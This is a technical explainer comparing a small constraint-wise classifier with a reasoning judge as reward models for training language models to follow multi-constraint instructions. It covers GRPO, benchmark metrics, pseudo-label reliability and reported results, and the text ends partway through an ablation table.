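# Constraint-wise binary classification as a reward model for instruction following

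## Instructions with several constraints and the reward signal

Constraint-wise binary classification scores a language model's responses while the model learns, by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions with several requirements. A small model reads a response and one requirement, then returns the probability that the response meets it. The training procedure combines these probabilities into a reward. The main alternative is a generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Most of the direct evidence comparing the two comes from models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained in 2025 and 2026.

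Suppose a user asks for a poem about a curious cat, with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) use this request in *Instructions are all you need* to illustrate their self-supervised classifier. Before training, their model listed all three requirements in its reasoning but then wrote a 15-sentence poem with no title and many commas. After training, its poem met all three. The example shows that a model can restate a requirement correctly and still break it, though one chosen example is weak evidence of how often this happens. The poem becomes much harder to grade if the user also wants it to have a playful tone and suit a six-year-old. Requirements about tone and audience both occur in Ren and colleagues' training data.

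Each of the five requirements is a constraint. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints by how they can be checked. Simple rules or code can verify a hard constraint, while a soft constraint needs a judgment about meaning. The title, the sentence limit and the ban on commas are hard, while the tone and the audience are soft. The dividing line depends on how much code a researcher is willing to write. Peng and colleagues treat only length, format and keyword constraints as hard, which makes about 78% of the constraints in their training data soft. Ren and colleagues list 23 hard types and 25 soft ones, and 62% of the constraints in their five-constraint instructions are soft.

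### What a scorer returns for one draft

The policy is the language model being trained. It samples a response to the instruction, a reward model or a program scores the response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Suppose the policy's draft of the poem has its title in the correct brackets, is eight sentences long, and has one comma, in the last line. Its tone is playful throughout, but it calls the cat "perspicacious". Short programs can check the hard constraints, giving 1 for the title, 1 for the sentence limit and 0 for the commas. Scoring tone and audience requires a model, and there are three basic kinds.

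A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator, human or machine, has marked one as better. Comparisons of this sort are the typical training data for reward models, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes. The model gives each response a single number r, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If the cat draft gets 1.7 and a rival draft gets 0.6, the model puts the probability that the cat draft is the better one at σ(1.1), or 75%. For the cat draft alone it returns 1.7, and nobody can tell from that number whether the trouble is the comma or the vocabulary.

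A generative judge returns text. Asked about the audience, it might write that the rhymes are simple and the story is easy to follow, but few six-year-olds know the word "perspicacious", so the answer is no. The form of the verdict depends on the prompt. With one prompt that Ren and colleagues borrow for a baseline, the judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives a score out of five, with points for relevance, completeness and helpfulness. That prompt does not mention constraints. Peng and colleagues ask their judge for a 0 or a 1.

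A classifier head is a small output layer on top of a language model, in the place of the layer that predicts the next word. It produces two raw scores, or logits, one for "not met" and one for "met", and a standard formula converts them into a probability:

P(met) = exp(z_met) / (exp(z_met) + exp(z_not met))

For the tone of the cat draft, the logits might be 2.4 for "met" and 0.2 for "not met", which gives a probability of 0.90 that the constraint is met. For the audience, they might be 0.25 and 1.1, which gives 0.30. The classifier writes no explanation, so these two probabilities are the only feedback. In Ren and colleagues' version, the input is the response and the one constraint, without the rest of the instruction, so a playful poem about a dog could score just as well on tone.

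The score of 0.30 is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the poem is suitable for a six-year-old, not a measure of how suitable it is. A binary label cannot represent partial satisfaction. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that check constraint by constraint, adds a third label, "partial", which could plausibly apply to a poem with a single difficult word.

### From rewards to updates

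Both Ren and colleagues and Peng and colleagues train their policies with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and measures each against the others. The advantage of response i is

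A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and a response with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward scores the whole response, every token in it receives the same advantage. The comma in the last line of the poem gets no more blame than the title. The policy can find out that commas cost reward only because, over many groups, drafts without them tend to score higher.

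In a group of five drafts of the cat poem, one draft might meet two of the five constraints, three might meet three, and one might meet four. (Ren and colleagues use groups of five, Peng and colleagues use 16, and *DeepSeekMath* uses 64.) If the reward is the share of constraints met, the rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.126. The weakest draft gets an advantage of −1.58, the three in the middle get zero, and the strongest gets +1.58.

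If the reward is instead 1 for a perfect draft and 0 for any other, all five rewards are 0, so every numerator in the formula and the standard deviation are also zero. *DSPO* (2025) describes the resulting advantage as zero or undefined. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, which makes the advantage zero. The same happens when all five drafts are perfect. A zero advantage gives a zero policy gradient, so the policy learns nothing about the constraints from the group. The original GRPO objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which can still change the weights, but this penalty doesn't depend on whether the drafts meet the constraints.

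Groups like this are common in mathematical training, where the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct samples kept growing during training, so each batch held fewer prompts the model could learn from. It therefore keeps sampling and discards every group that is all right or all wrong. When *DAPO* added its changes one at a time, this filter came last and raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applied the same filter and discarded 60.7% of its generated groups. The same arithmetic applies to poems with five constraints, though these figures do not carry over directly.

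Nearly identical rewards cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. Five drafts with rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 get the same advantages as the drafts above, with −1.58 for the lowest and +1.58 for the highest, even though a whole constraint separated the neighbours there and only a hundredth of a point separates them here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias toward questions that nearly every sample gets right or nearly every sample gets wrong, which have a low standard deviation and hence larger advantages. A scorer that returns probabilities will seldom produce an exact tie, so the gradient seldom vanishes, but a gap of 0.01 between two poems may not reflect any difference in the poems themselves.

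### How the benchmarks count

Three benchmarks recur in the evidence. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, all of which a program can check. The bracketed title, the sentence limit and the ban on commas are among the 25. *DIAL* (2026) still uses IFEval and reports baseline scores from 61.7% to 83.4% for five open models. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of 4.24 constraints each, and GPT-4o judges every constraint from a checklist. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. Programs check its closed-ended tasks and GPT-4 checks the open-ended ones.

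*Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) classifies IFEval as a benchmark for hard constraints, CFBench as one for soft constraints, and FollowBench as one for both. The soft label fits CFBench only loosely, since its constraints include 559 numerical ones and 411 on format. A program could check many of these, but they look soft because CFBench uses a language model to check them.

All three benchmarks report two quantities under different names.

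| Benchmark | Share of constraints met | Share of prompts with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
| CFBench | Constraint Satisfaction Rate (CSR) | Instruction Satisfaction Rate (ISR) |
| FollowBench | Soft Satisfaction Rate (SSR) | Hard Satisfaction Rate (HSR) |

The metrics' terms are easy to confuse. "Instruction" means a single constraint in the IFEval metric but the whole prompt in the CFBench metric, and "hard" and "soft" in FollowBench are unrelated to hard and soft constraints. The metrics can also score the same response differently. The cat draft, which has a comma and an unsuitable word, meets three of its five constraints, so it scores 60% if the metric averages constraints met and zero if the metric counts only prompts with every constraint met.

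The gap between the share of constraints met and the share of prompts fully satisfied widens as constraints accumulate. On IFEval, whose prompts started out with one to three constraints each, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. On CFBench, GPT-4o met 88.6% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 65.3% of the prompts, and on the harder half of the set it managed 81.6% and 43.8%. Multiplying probabilities explains most of this gap. If a model met each constraint with a probability of 88.6%, independently of the rest, it would fully satisfy about 60% of prompts at an average of 4.24 constraints each. The actual figure is a little higher, presumably because failures cluster in difficult prompts. GPT-4o also judged the responses, so its own scores deserve some caution.

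Checks of hard constraints can also go wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a required closing phrase that a model puts in bold, which fails a plain string match because of the asterisks. They therefore report a strict score and a loose one. A response passes the loose test if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the markdown asterisks, without the first line or without the last line. The bold phrase then passes, but they acknowledge that a response that broke the rule can pass too. For example, the cat draft's only comma is in its last line, so it fails the strict test for commas but passes the loose one.

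These details determine which scores can be compared. Ren and colleagues report the share of prompts with every constraint met on all three benchmarks, with loose scoring on IFEval. Peng and colleagues report the share of constraints met on FollowBench, so the two sets of FollowBench results measure different things. On CFBench both papers report a figure labelled ISR, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training scores 47.0 in one and 74.0 in the other, and GPT-4o scores 65.3 and 80.0. CFBench scores can therefore be compared safely only within a single paper. On IFEval with loose scoring, the two papers report nearly the same score for the Qwen model (73.9 and 74.1).

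### Splitting the check and writing out the reasoning

The dispute over binary checks and generative judges involves two separate decisions. One is whether the scorer gives a verdict on each constraint or a single result for the whole response, and the other is whether it writes out reasoning before it answers. A generative judge can take the constraints one at a time and answer yes or no to each, while a model that writes no reasoning can score a whole response at once, as a Bradley-Terry model does.

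Ren and colleagues tested scorers of all four combinations. Their reasoning judge was QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues also use it in their method, VerIF.

| | No written reasoning | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **A verdict on each constraint** | Constraint-wise classifier, 7 billion parameters | QwQ-32B, scoring constraint by constraint |
| **One result for the response** | Bradley-Terry reward model, 7 billion parameters | QwQ-32B as in VerIF, one verdict on all soft constraints together |

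The classifier returns 0.90 for the cat draft's tone and 0.30 for its audience. If QwQ-32B scored each constraint separately, it would write a passage of reasoning for each and probably answer yes for the tone and no for the audience. Under VerIF, it would assess both constraints in one passage and return a single 0, because the draft fails if it misses either constraint. The Bradley-Terry model returns a score of 1.7.

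Some systems combine features of more than one row. The FollowBench judge, for example, reads all the constraints in one pass but is prompted to list a separate YES or NO for each. This gives the same detail as a split check without a separate call for each constraint.

The classifier and the VerIF judge differ in both decisions, and also in size (7 billion versus 32 billion parameters) and training. If one of them produces a better policy, the result alone cannot show which difference was responsible. The two QwQ-32B cells are easier to interpret because they use the same model and differ only in splitting. The table has no equally clean pair for written reasoning, because moving from the left column to the right in either row also brings in a larger model with different training.

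## The case for a small classifier that checks one constraint at a time

The constraint-wise classifier comes from a group at Fudan University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) introduced it that August in *Beyond the Trade-off* to improve reasoning models, which do well at mathematics but often neglect parts of an instruction. Their October paper, *Instructions are all you need*, extended the method to ordinary instruction-tuned models. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published a revised version in July 2026.

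Ren and colleagues begin by criticizing the usual ways of rewarding soft constraints, which are grading responses with a stronger model, training a smaller grader on the stronger model's judgments, or paying people to label examples. Strong models are often proprietary or expensive to run, and generative ones slow training, especially when each response has several constraints to check. Ren and colleagues add that the stronger model's ability can limit how much the policy improves.

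The claim about ability is the weakest of these. A policy that imitates a teacher's answers will have trouble surpassing the teacher, but a judge only has to recognize a good answer, which is often easier than writing one. Ren and colleagues' own results support this. They used a classifier with 7 billion parameters to train a policy with 32 billion, and the policy improved.

Ren and colleagues also complain that rewards are sparse. If a policy is rewarded only for meeting every constraint in an instruction, and it rarely does, it rarely gets a reward. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of drafts that all score zero. To address this, Ren and colleagues average a separate score for each constraint and add simplified instructions with fewer constraints. Both changes would work equally well with a generative judge, so sparse rewards are a reason to check each constraint separately. Only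 the cost of supervision favours a small classifier over a large judge.

Rewarding a model rule by rule predates both papers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that had to follow a list of detailed rules. Human raters judged whether a dialogue broke a particular rule, and DeepMind trained a classifier on their judgments. The classifier estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a dialogue, and this estimate formed part of the reward. Sparrow's violation rate fell to 8% under adversarial conditions, and DeepMind listed better detection of violations as future work. Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation, so raters could build up many judgments about each rule. Constraints in instructions vary from user to user, which makes hand labelling much less practical. Ren and colleagues'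 main contribution is a way to get the labels without raters.

### From a seed instruction to a pair of labels

Ren and colleagues collected 3,000 seed instructions from several public datasets. GPT-4o proposed five constraints to add to each seed, without rewording the seed. Its prompt listed suggested constraint types and allowed it to invent others. For example, one seed asked for the main emotion in a sentence about someone who weeps with happiness while accepting an award. The added constraints were to include the word "exuberant", to include a character with mixed emotions, to stay within 25 words, to write in the style of a psychological evaluation report, and to suit high school psychology students.

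Ren and colleagues give this as an example of soft constraints, although a short program could check the word limit and the required word. Their printed list of 25 types, apparently the soft ones, also includes word, sentence and paragraph counts. So the share of soft constraints in their data probably overstates how much of it has to be read for meaning. The classifier may also have to learn to count, which a program does without error.

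Each instruction then becomes a series of up to five instructions. Level 1 contains the seed with its first constraint, level 2 adds the second, and so on. Suppose the constraints on the cat poem come in the order title, sentence limit, commas, tone, audience. The level 3 instruction is to write a poem about a curious cat with a bracketed title, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Level 4 adds a playful tone. The levels contain 13,570 instructions in total, from 2,806 with one constraint to 2,619 with five.

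The series also supplies the labels. The model writes a response at each level, including a poem o_3 from the level 3 prompt and a poem o_4 from the level 4 prompt. Only the level 4 prompt mentioned tone, so Ren and colleagues give o_4 the label 1 for "playful tone" and o_3 the label 0. These are pseudo-labels, because they are based on which prompt produced each poem, without anyone reading the poems.

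The classifier learns from such pairs by minimizing binary cross-entropy, which for constraint k is

loss = −log f(o_k, c_k) − log(1 − f(o_{k−1}, c_k))

where c_k is the constraint and f is the classifier's probability that the response meets it. The softmax function computes f from the classifier's two logits. Suppose that, partway through training, f is 0.90 for o_4 and 0.70 for o_3. The loss is −log 0.90 − log 0.30, or about 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.31. The pressure on the gap between the two logits is the difference between the probability and the label, so it is 0.10 upward for o_4 and 0.70 downward for o_3. Most of this update goes into lowering the score of the poem whose prompt did not mention tone.

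That is the right thing to learn if o_3 is solemn. But a poem about a curious cat may well be playful even if the prompt doesn't require it, and then the classifier learns to give a playful poem a low score for playfulness.

For the full training run, Ren and colleagues produced three classifiers by fine-tuning all the weights of three models, with three passes over 14,058 examples. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores policies of its own size, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores the larger Qwen policies, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores the Llama policy.

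### Whether the pseudo-labels are right

The labelling rule gives a wrong 0 when a response meets a constraint that its prompt left out, and a wrong 1 when a response misses a constraint that its prompt included.

The first kind of error is much more likely for some constraints than others. Ren and colleagues give an example in which the constraint is to impose a time limit on a role-play. The positive response sets the events over a single week, with rumours starting on Monday and an argument on Thursday, while the negative response doesn't mention time. Few writers would add such a schedule unprompted, so the rule works well here. But their list of constraint types also includes "No responses about political topics" and "Output in English". Nearly every English poem about a cat meets both, whether or not the prompt asked for them.

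Wrong positive labels should also be fairly common, since models often miss constraints, which is why they need the training. Ren and colleagues report that on CFBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct meets 80% of constraints before training and Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, meets 73%. If their training constraints are about as difficult, 20% to 27% of the positive labels would be wrong. One of the listed types deliberately combines requirements that are hard to satisfy together, so a response will often fail it even when the prompt included it, adding to the wrong labels.

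Some arithmetic shows how much of this error the method can absorb. Let a be the probability that a response meets a constraint when its prompt includes the constraint, and b the probability when its prompt leaves it out. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, then 20% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative labels are wrong. Now take a classifier that can tell perfectly whether a response meets the constraint but has only these labels to learn from. It would settle on

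- a / (a + b) = 0.73 for responses that meet the constraint
- (1 − a) / (2 − a − b) = 0.22 for responses that do not.

Both probabilities are too close to 0.5, but the better response still scores higher whenever a is greater than b. For the ban on political topics, a and b are both close to 1, so the classifier would learn to return about 0.5 for a poem that obeys the ban.

The calculation assumes that the wrong labels occur at random. They may not, because o_k always comes from a longer prompt than o_{k−1}. The classifier could learn to detect signs of a longer prompt, such as a longer or stiffer response, instead of checking the constraint.

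In the October version, Ren and colleagues assumed that o_k is likely to satisfy constraint k while o_{k−1} does not. In the main text of the ACL version, they claim only that o_k adheres to the constraint more strongly than o_{k−1}. This is much easier to believe, and it is enough to get the ordering right in the calculation above. However, the new claim is comparative and the loss function did not change, so two playful poems, one slightly more playful than the other, still get a 1 and a 0. A Bradley-Terry loss would fit a comparative claim better, but its scores have no fixed threshold that separates "met" from "not met".

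Ren and colleagues checked the labels against human rankings. They took 50 instructions from the classifier's training data, each with five constraints and the five responses from levels 1 to 5. Three computer science students ranked the responses by how many of the five constraints each satisfied, settling disagreements by majority vote. Under the labelling rule, the level 5 response should rank first and the level 1 response last. Kendall's tau between the predicted and human rankings was 94.0. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, here multiplied by 100. Without ties, a tau of 94.0 means the rankings agree on 97% of pairs.

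This is good evidence for the comparative claim. Five responses make ten pairs, and some are easy to rank, such as level 1 against level 5. The labels depend only on the four pairs of neighbouring levels. But even if every disagreement were in those four pairs, the rankings would still agree on more than 92% of neighbouring pairs.

The evidence for the labels themselves is weaker, because no student judged whether a response met an individual constraint. When two responses looked very similar, the students were told to put first the one that met the constraints more clearly and completely. A student could therefore rank o_4 above o_3 while considering both poems playful. The ranking would then match the prediction even though the label of 0 for o_3 was wrong. Ren and colleagues write that their pseudo-labels agree with human preference judgments in over 90% of cases, but this figure measures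 agreement on rankings, not the share of correct labels.

Their other test comes closer. They annotated the training data by hand, trained a second classifier on the manual labels with the same settings, and held out 10% of the data for testing. The original classifier reached 85.3% accuracy and the one trained on manual labels reached 86.1%. Ren and colleagues do not state outright which labels the test set used. The most natural reading is that it was a tenth of the manually annotated data, in which case both figures measure agreement with people and the pseudo-labels did almost no harm. If the test set instead kept its pseudo-labels, 85.3% would only measure how well the classifier predicts which prompt produced a response.

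Assuming manual test labels, chance alone could easily produce the gap of 0.8 points, which amounts to 11 examples out of about 1,400 (a tenth of 14,058). Both classifiers' error rate of about one in seven is more informative. Manual labels barely help, so most of the errors must have another cause. One possible cause is that the classifier sees the response and the constraint but not the rest of the instruction. Another is that people disagree about matters like tone.

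### Results across model sizes

For the main experiments, Ren and colleagues mixed the 13,570 instructions with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions to preserve the models' general abilities. Programs scored the hard constraints, the classifier scored the soft ones, and the reward was the average of these scores. The table gives the ACL version's figures for the share of prompts on which each model met every constraint, before and after training. Models with "Distill" or "R1" in their names are reasoning models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

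| Policy | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6 → 65.2 | 22.0 → 29.0 | 34.6 → 39.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3 → 58.8 | 17.0 → 20.0 | 22.7 → 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 52.0 | 55.1 → 57.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 36.0 → 42.0 | 41.7 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 → 83.0 | 34.0 → 40.0 | 53.8 → 57.5 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 60.4 → 63.8 |
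| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 → 83.7 | 55.0 → 64.0 | 51.2 → 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.4 → 85.0 | 59.0 → 63.0 | 65.1 → 66.8 |

Every score in the table rises, with average gains of 10.1 points on IFEval, 5.3 on CFBench and 4.1 on FollowBench. The IFEval gains are the least informative about the classifier, because programs can check all of that benchmark's constraints, and programs supplied the rewards for hard constraints in training. The classifier's contribution is more likely to show up on CFBench and FollowBench, where the gains are about half as large, though some of those gains must also come from the hard constraints.

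The gains also tend to shrink as the starting score rises. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points on IFEval, which is 14 of its 541 prompts. Ren and colleagues report one score per model and benchmark, with no repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how many of the smaller gains would recur in a second run.

It is also unclear which classifier trained the Llama policy. In the October version, Ren and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter Qwen classifier as the reward model for every policy above 1.5 billion parameters. In the ACL version, they assign the Llama policy a classifier built on Llama, yet the trained policy's scores are identical in both versions on all eight benchmarks. If the October description is accurate, a classifier from one model family can usefully score a policy from another, which would be a more interesting result than the one they now report.

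Ren and colleagues call IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench in-domain, because their training data contains similar types of constraint. In the August paper they credit their list of 25 types to CFBench. They also tested five benchmarks with other kinds of constraint:

- ComplexBench combines several constraints in one instruction.
- WritingBench covers creative and professional writing.
- Collie generates constraints on words, sentences and paragraphs from a grammar.
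- AgentIF uses instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.
- MultiChallenge tests conversations over several turns.

The scores rise in 38 of these 40 comparisons, but the gains are smaller. The average gain is 3.0 points on ComplexBench, 2.5 on Collie, 2.8 on AgentIF and 3.6 on MultiChallenge. Two reasoning models raised the MultiChallenge average considerably by gaining 9.6 and 7.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 0.4. On WritingBench, where the models score between about 4 and 8, most gains are 0.1 or 0.2.

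The two losses are a negligible drop of 0.3 on AgentIF for Distill-Qwen-7B and a drop from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The second is larger than any gain on that benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that this model had already trained extensively on writing and that further training interfered, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that training a policy to meet constraints may make its prose worse.

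Mathematics scores also fell slightly. In the August paper, Ren and colleagues averaged 30 attempts per question on the AIME mathematics competition. Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 51.2 to 49.9 on the 2024 questions and from 38.7 to 36.0 on the 2025 questions, even though its training data included thousands of mathematics problems. It improved from 69.5 to 71.9 on FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, and its average over six general benchmarks stayed at 52.0. Ren and colleagues regard instruction following and reasoning as distinct abilities, and think that training one often weakens the other.

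They attribute the improvement to greater consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer. The untrained model in the cat poem example listed the constraints and then ignored them. To see whether this was typical, they asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well reasoning and response matched. For Distill-Qwen-7B, the rating rose from 56.9 to 63.9 on IFEval and from 52.6 to 63.8 on CFBench. This shows that the example is not an isolated case, but not that consistency caused the improvement. If a model's reasoning lists all the constraints, any change that helps its answers meet more of them will also make the answers match the reasoning better.

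### What the simplified instructions add

Ren and colleagues call the series of simplified instructions an incremental constraint curriculum. To measure its effect, they trained Distill-Qwen-7B again on the multi-constraint instructions without breaking them down. The August paper gives the absolute scores.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained without the curriculum | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
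| IFEval | 61.7 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 25.1 | 27.0 |

Without the curriculum, the policy keeps 6 of its 10 points of improvement on IFEval, about half of its improvement on FollowBench and ComplexBench, and none on Collie. The curriculum accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, at least for this model, so any comparison between the classifier and another reward model should use the same curriculum for both.

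It is less clear why adding instructions with a single constraint helps. Ren and colleagues say that rewards are sparser without them, and support this with a plot of average reward during training. But the reward is already an average over constraints, so a draft that meets two of five earns about 0.4, and groups of drafts that all score zero should be uncommon. Single-constraint instructions would also raise the average reward simply because they are easier. It seems at least as plausible that they help because any difference in reward between two drafts must come from the one constraint, whereas with five it could come from any of them. Ren and colleagues did not test one explanation against the other.

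### How far the method is self-supervised

Ren and colleagues call the method self-supervised and label-free, meaning that it needs no human annotations, preference datasets or external reward model. However, GPT-4o, a stronger proprietary model, wrote the constraints for every training instruction.

They answer that the self-supervision applies to "the outputs and labels, not the instructions". They also argue that GPT-4o contributes little, and cite an experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Distill-Qwen-7B trained on QwQ-32B's responses to the same instructions. Its IFEval score rose by only one point, to 62.7, and its FollowBench score fell from 41.7 to 39.2. Reinforcement learning on those instructions brought the scores to 71.7 and 49.1. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the training method.

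The answer is fair but incomplete. GPT-4o writes its constraints once and never judges a response, so the policy gets no verdicts from a stronger model. A generative judge would have to supply verdicts thousands of times during training. But the fine-tuning experiment shows only that imitating QwQ-32B does not work well on this data, not that the method would work with constraints from a weaker model. Ren and colleagues also compared their method with Self-Rewarding, in which the model grades its own responses, and ProxyReward, which relies on question-and-answer pairs from a strong model. These reached 65.1 and 68.4 on IFEval, but they used the same instructions, so the comparison holds GPT-4o's contribution constant. The paper lacks an experiment in which the policy writes its own constraints.

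The method also relies on less obvious outside help. People wrote the programs that check 23 types of hard constraint, and the 6,430 mathematics and science questions need known answers so that the policy can be rewarded for correct responses. A classifier built on a smaller model provides the rewards for the policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so for them "self" refers at best to the model family.

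The August paper depended more directly on a stronger model. To prepare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues first fine-tuned it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses to 1,361 instructions. This lowered its FollowBench score from 55.1 to 49.4, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 52.7. Its IFEval score, however, rose from 73.9 to 83.9 over both stages. In the October paper, the same model's FollowBench score rose from 55.1 to 57.5, but its IFEval score reached only 78.9. The two papers also report different CFBench scores for the untrained model, 38.0 in August and 47.0 in October.

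*SEIF* (2026) extends self-supervision to the instructions. It trains an Instructor to write increasingly difficult instructions and a Follower to carry them out. A frozen copy of the latest Follower gives each response a 0 or 1 on every constraint, and the reward is the share of constraints met. The Instructor is rewarded for valid instructions that the Follower fails to satisfy. Another frozen copy rejects invalid or conflicting instructions, whereas Ren and colleagues rely on their list of types and the wording of GPT-4o's prompt to avoid them. *SEIF* needs no pseudo-labels because the Follower's copy judges the responses directly. But the policy's progress then depends on how well a model of its own ability can judge its work, and the copy will probably share the policy's misunderstandings of a constraint.

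## The case for a judge that reasons before its verdict

A classifier returns its probability in a single step, however subtle the constraint. In June 2025, Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that soft constraints need a more careful reading. Their method, VerIF, checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

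Peng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each IFEval prompt from two models and counted a prompt as solved if any answer met every constraint. The scores were over 20% higher than with one answer, and they concluded that the models already produced enough good answers for reinforcement learning to build on. But training also needs a way to pick out the good answers. TULU 3, an earlier project that released an open model and its training recipe, had rewarded only hard constraints, and they considered its improvement limited. In their pilot test, code was better at checking hard constraints and a reasoning model was better at checking soft ones.

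### Constraints taken from finished answers

Peng and colleagues sampled 25,000 instructions and their answers from four public datasets. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write constraints that each answer already met, such as a particular tone. Language models are poor at judging length, so Python scripts measured each answer and set the length limits. For the cat poem, they would start with a finished poem, find that it has eight sentences and a playful tone, and add both to the request. They then removed instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left 22,000 with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They call this dataset VerInstruct.

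Constraints written from an existing answer should rarely contradict each other, because at least that answer should meet them all. GPT-4o wrote the constraints for Ren and colleagues' classifier without an answer to work from, so there is no such assurance that they are compatible.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a short Python function for each hard constraint. Peng and colleagues read these functions and found almost no errors. Soft constraints get only a tag that sends them to the judge during training, so VerIF needs no labelled responses. Peng and colleagues class format constraints as hard, but they count them as soft in their figure of 78% soft constraints, because a program cannot easily check some of them, such as a required hierarchical structure. The judge therefore probably handles some format constraints too.

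### One verdict on all the soft constraints

The reward is the average of two scores:

reward = (code score + judge score) / 2

The code score is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and QwQ-32B's single verdict on the soft constraints works the same way. The reward can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1. The cat draft earns 0 because the comma breaks a hard constraint and "perspicacious" breaks a soft one. Removing the comma would raise the reward to 0.5.

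Peng and colleagues chose a single pass to save computation. At each training step, GRPO samples 16 responses to each of 32 instructions, so the judge has to evaluate 512 responses. If instructions average 6.2 constraints and 78% of those are soft, the judge has to evaluate nearly five soft constraints at once.

The two trained policies were R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and TULU 3 SFT, the version of TULU 3 trained on example answers but not yet put through preference training or reinforcement learning. The results also include the benchmarks Multi-IF, which extends IFEval-style constraints to several turns and languages, and SysBench, which tests whether a model obeys a system prompt.

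| Benchmark | TULU 3 SFT, before → after | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before → after | Finished TULU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, whole prompts | 68.4 → 84.5 | 59.9 → 75.6 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 → 54.0 | 32.7 → 41.9 | 51.2 |
| SysBench | 33.2 → 54.7 | 16.9 → 26.5 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench, share of constraints | 62.0 → 68.6 | 53.9 → 61.0 | 70.3 |
| CFBench, whole prompts | 63.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 72.0 |

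The gains are large, and they extend to conversations and other languages even though VerInstruct contains only single requests in English. The finished TULU 3, in the last column, is a demanding comparison because it started from the same SFT model and was then trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and with reinforcement learning. VerIF beats TULU 3 on IFEval, SysBench and the third turn of Multi-IF, ties on CFBench and loses on FollowBench.

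The IFEval figures are probably slightly too high, because Peng and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 20 steps and used IFEval to choose the best one. This favours copies that happened to do well on that benchmark. The best copies usually came within the first 200 steps, after the policy had seen at most 6,400 of the 22,000 instructions.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. TULU 3 SFT rose from 78.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 35.0 to 33.6 on the harder Omni-MATH.

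### Whether the judge has to reason

To test the choice of judge, Peng and colleagues trained TULU 3 SFT again with different scorers.

| Scorer during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
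| Code for hard, soft ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
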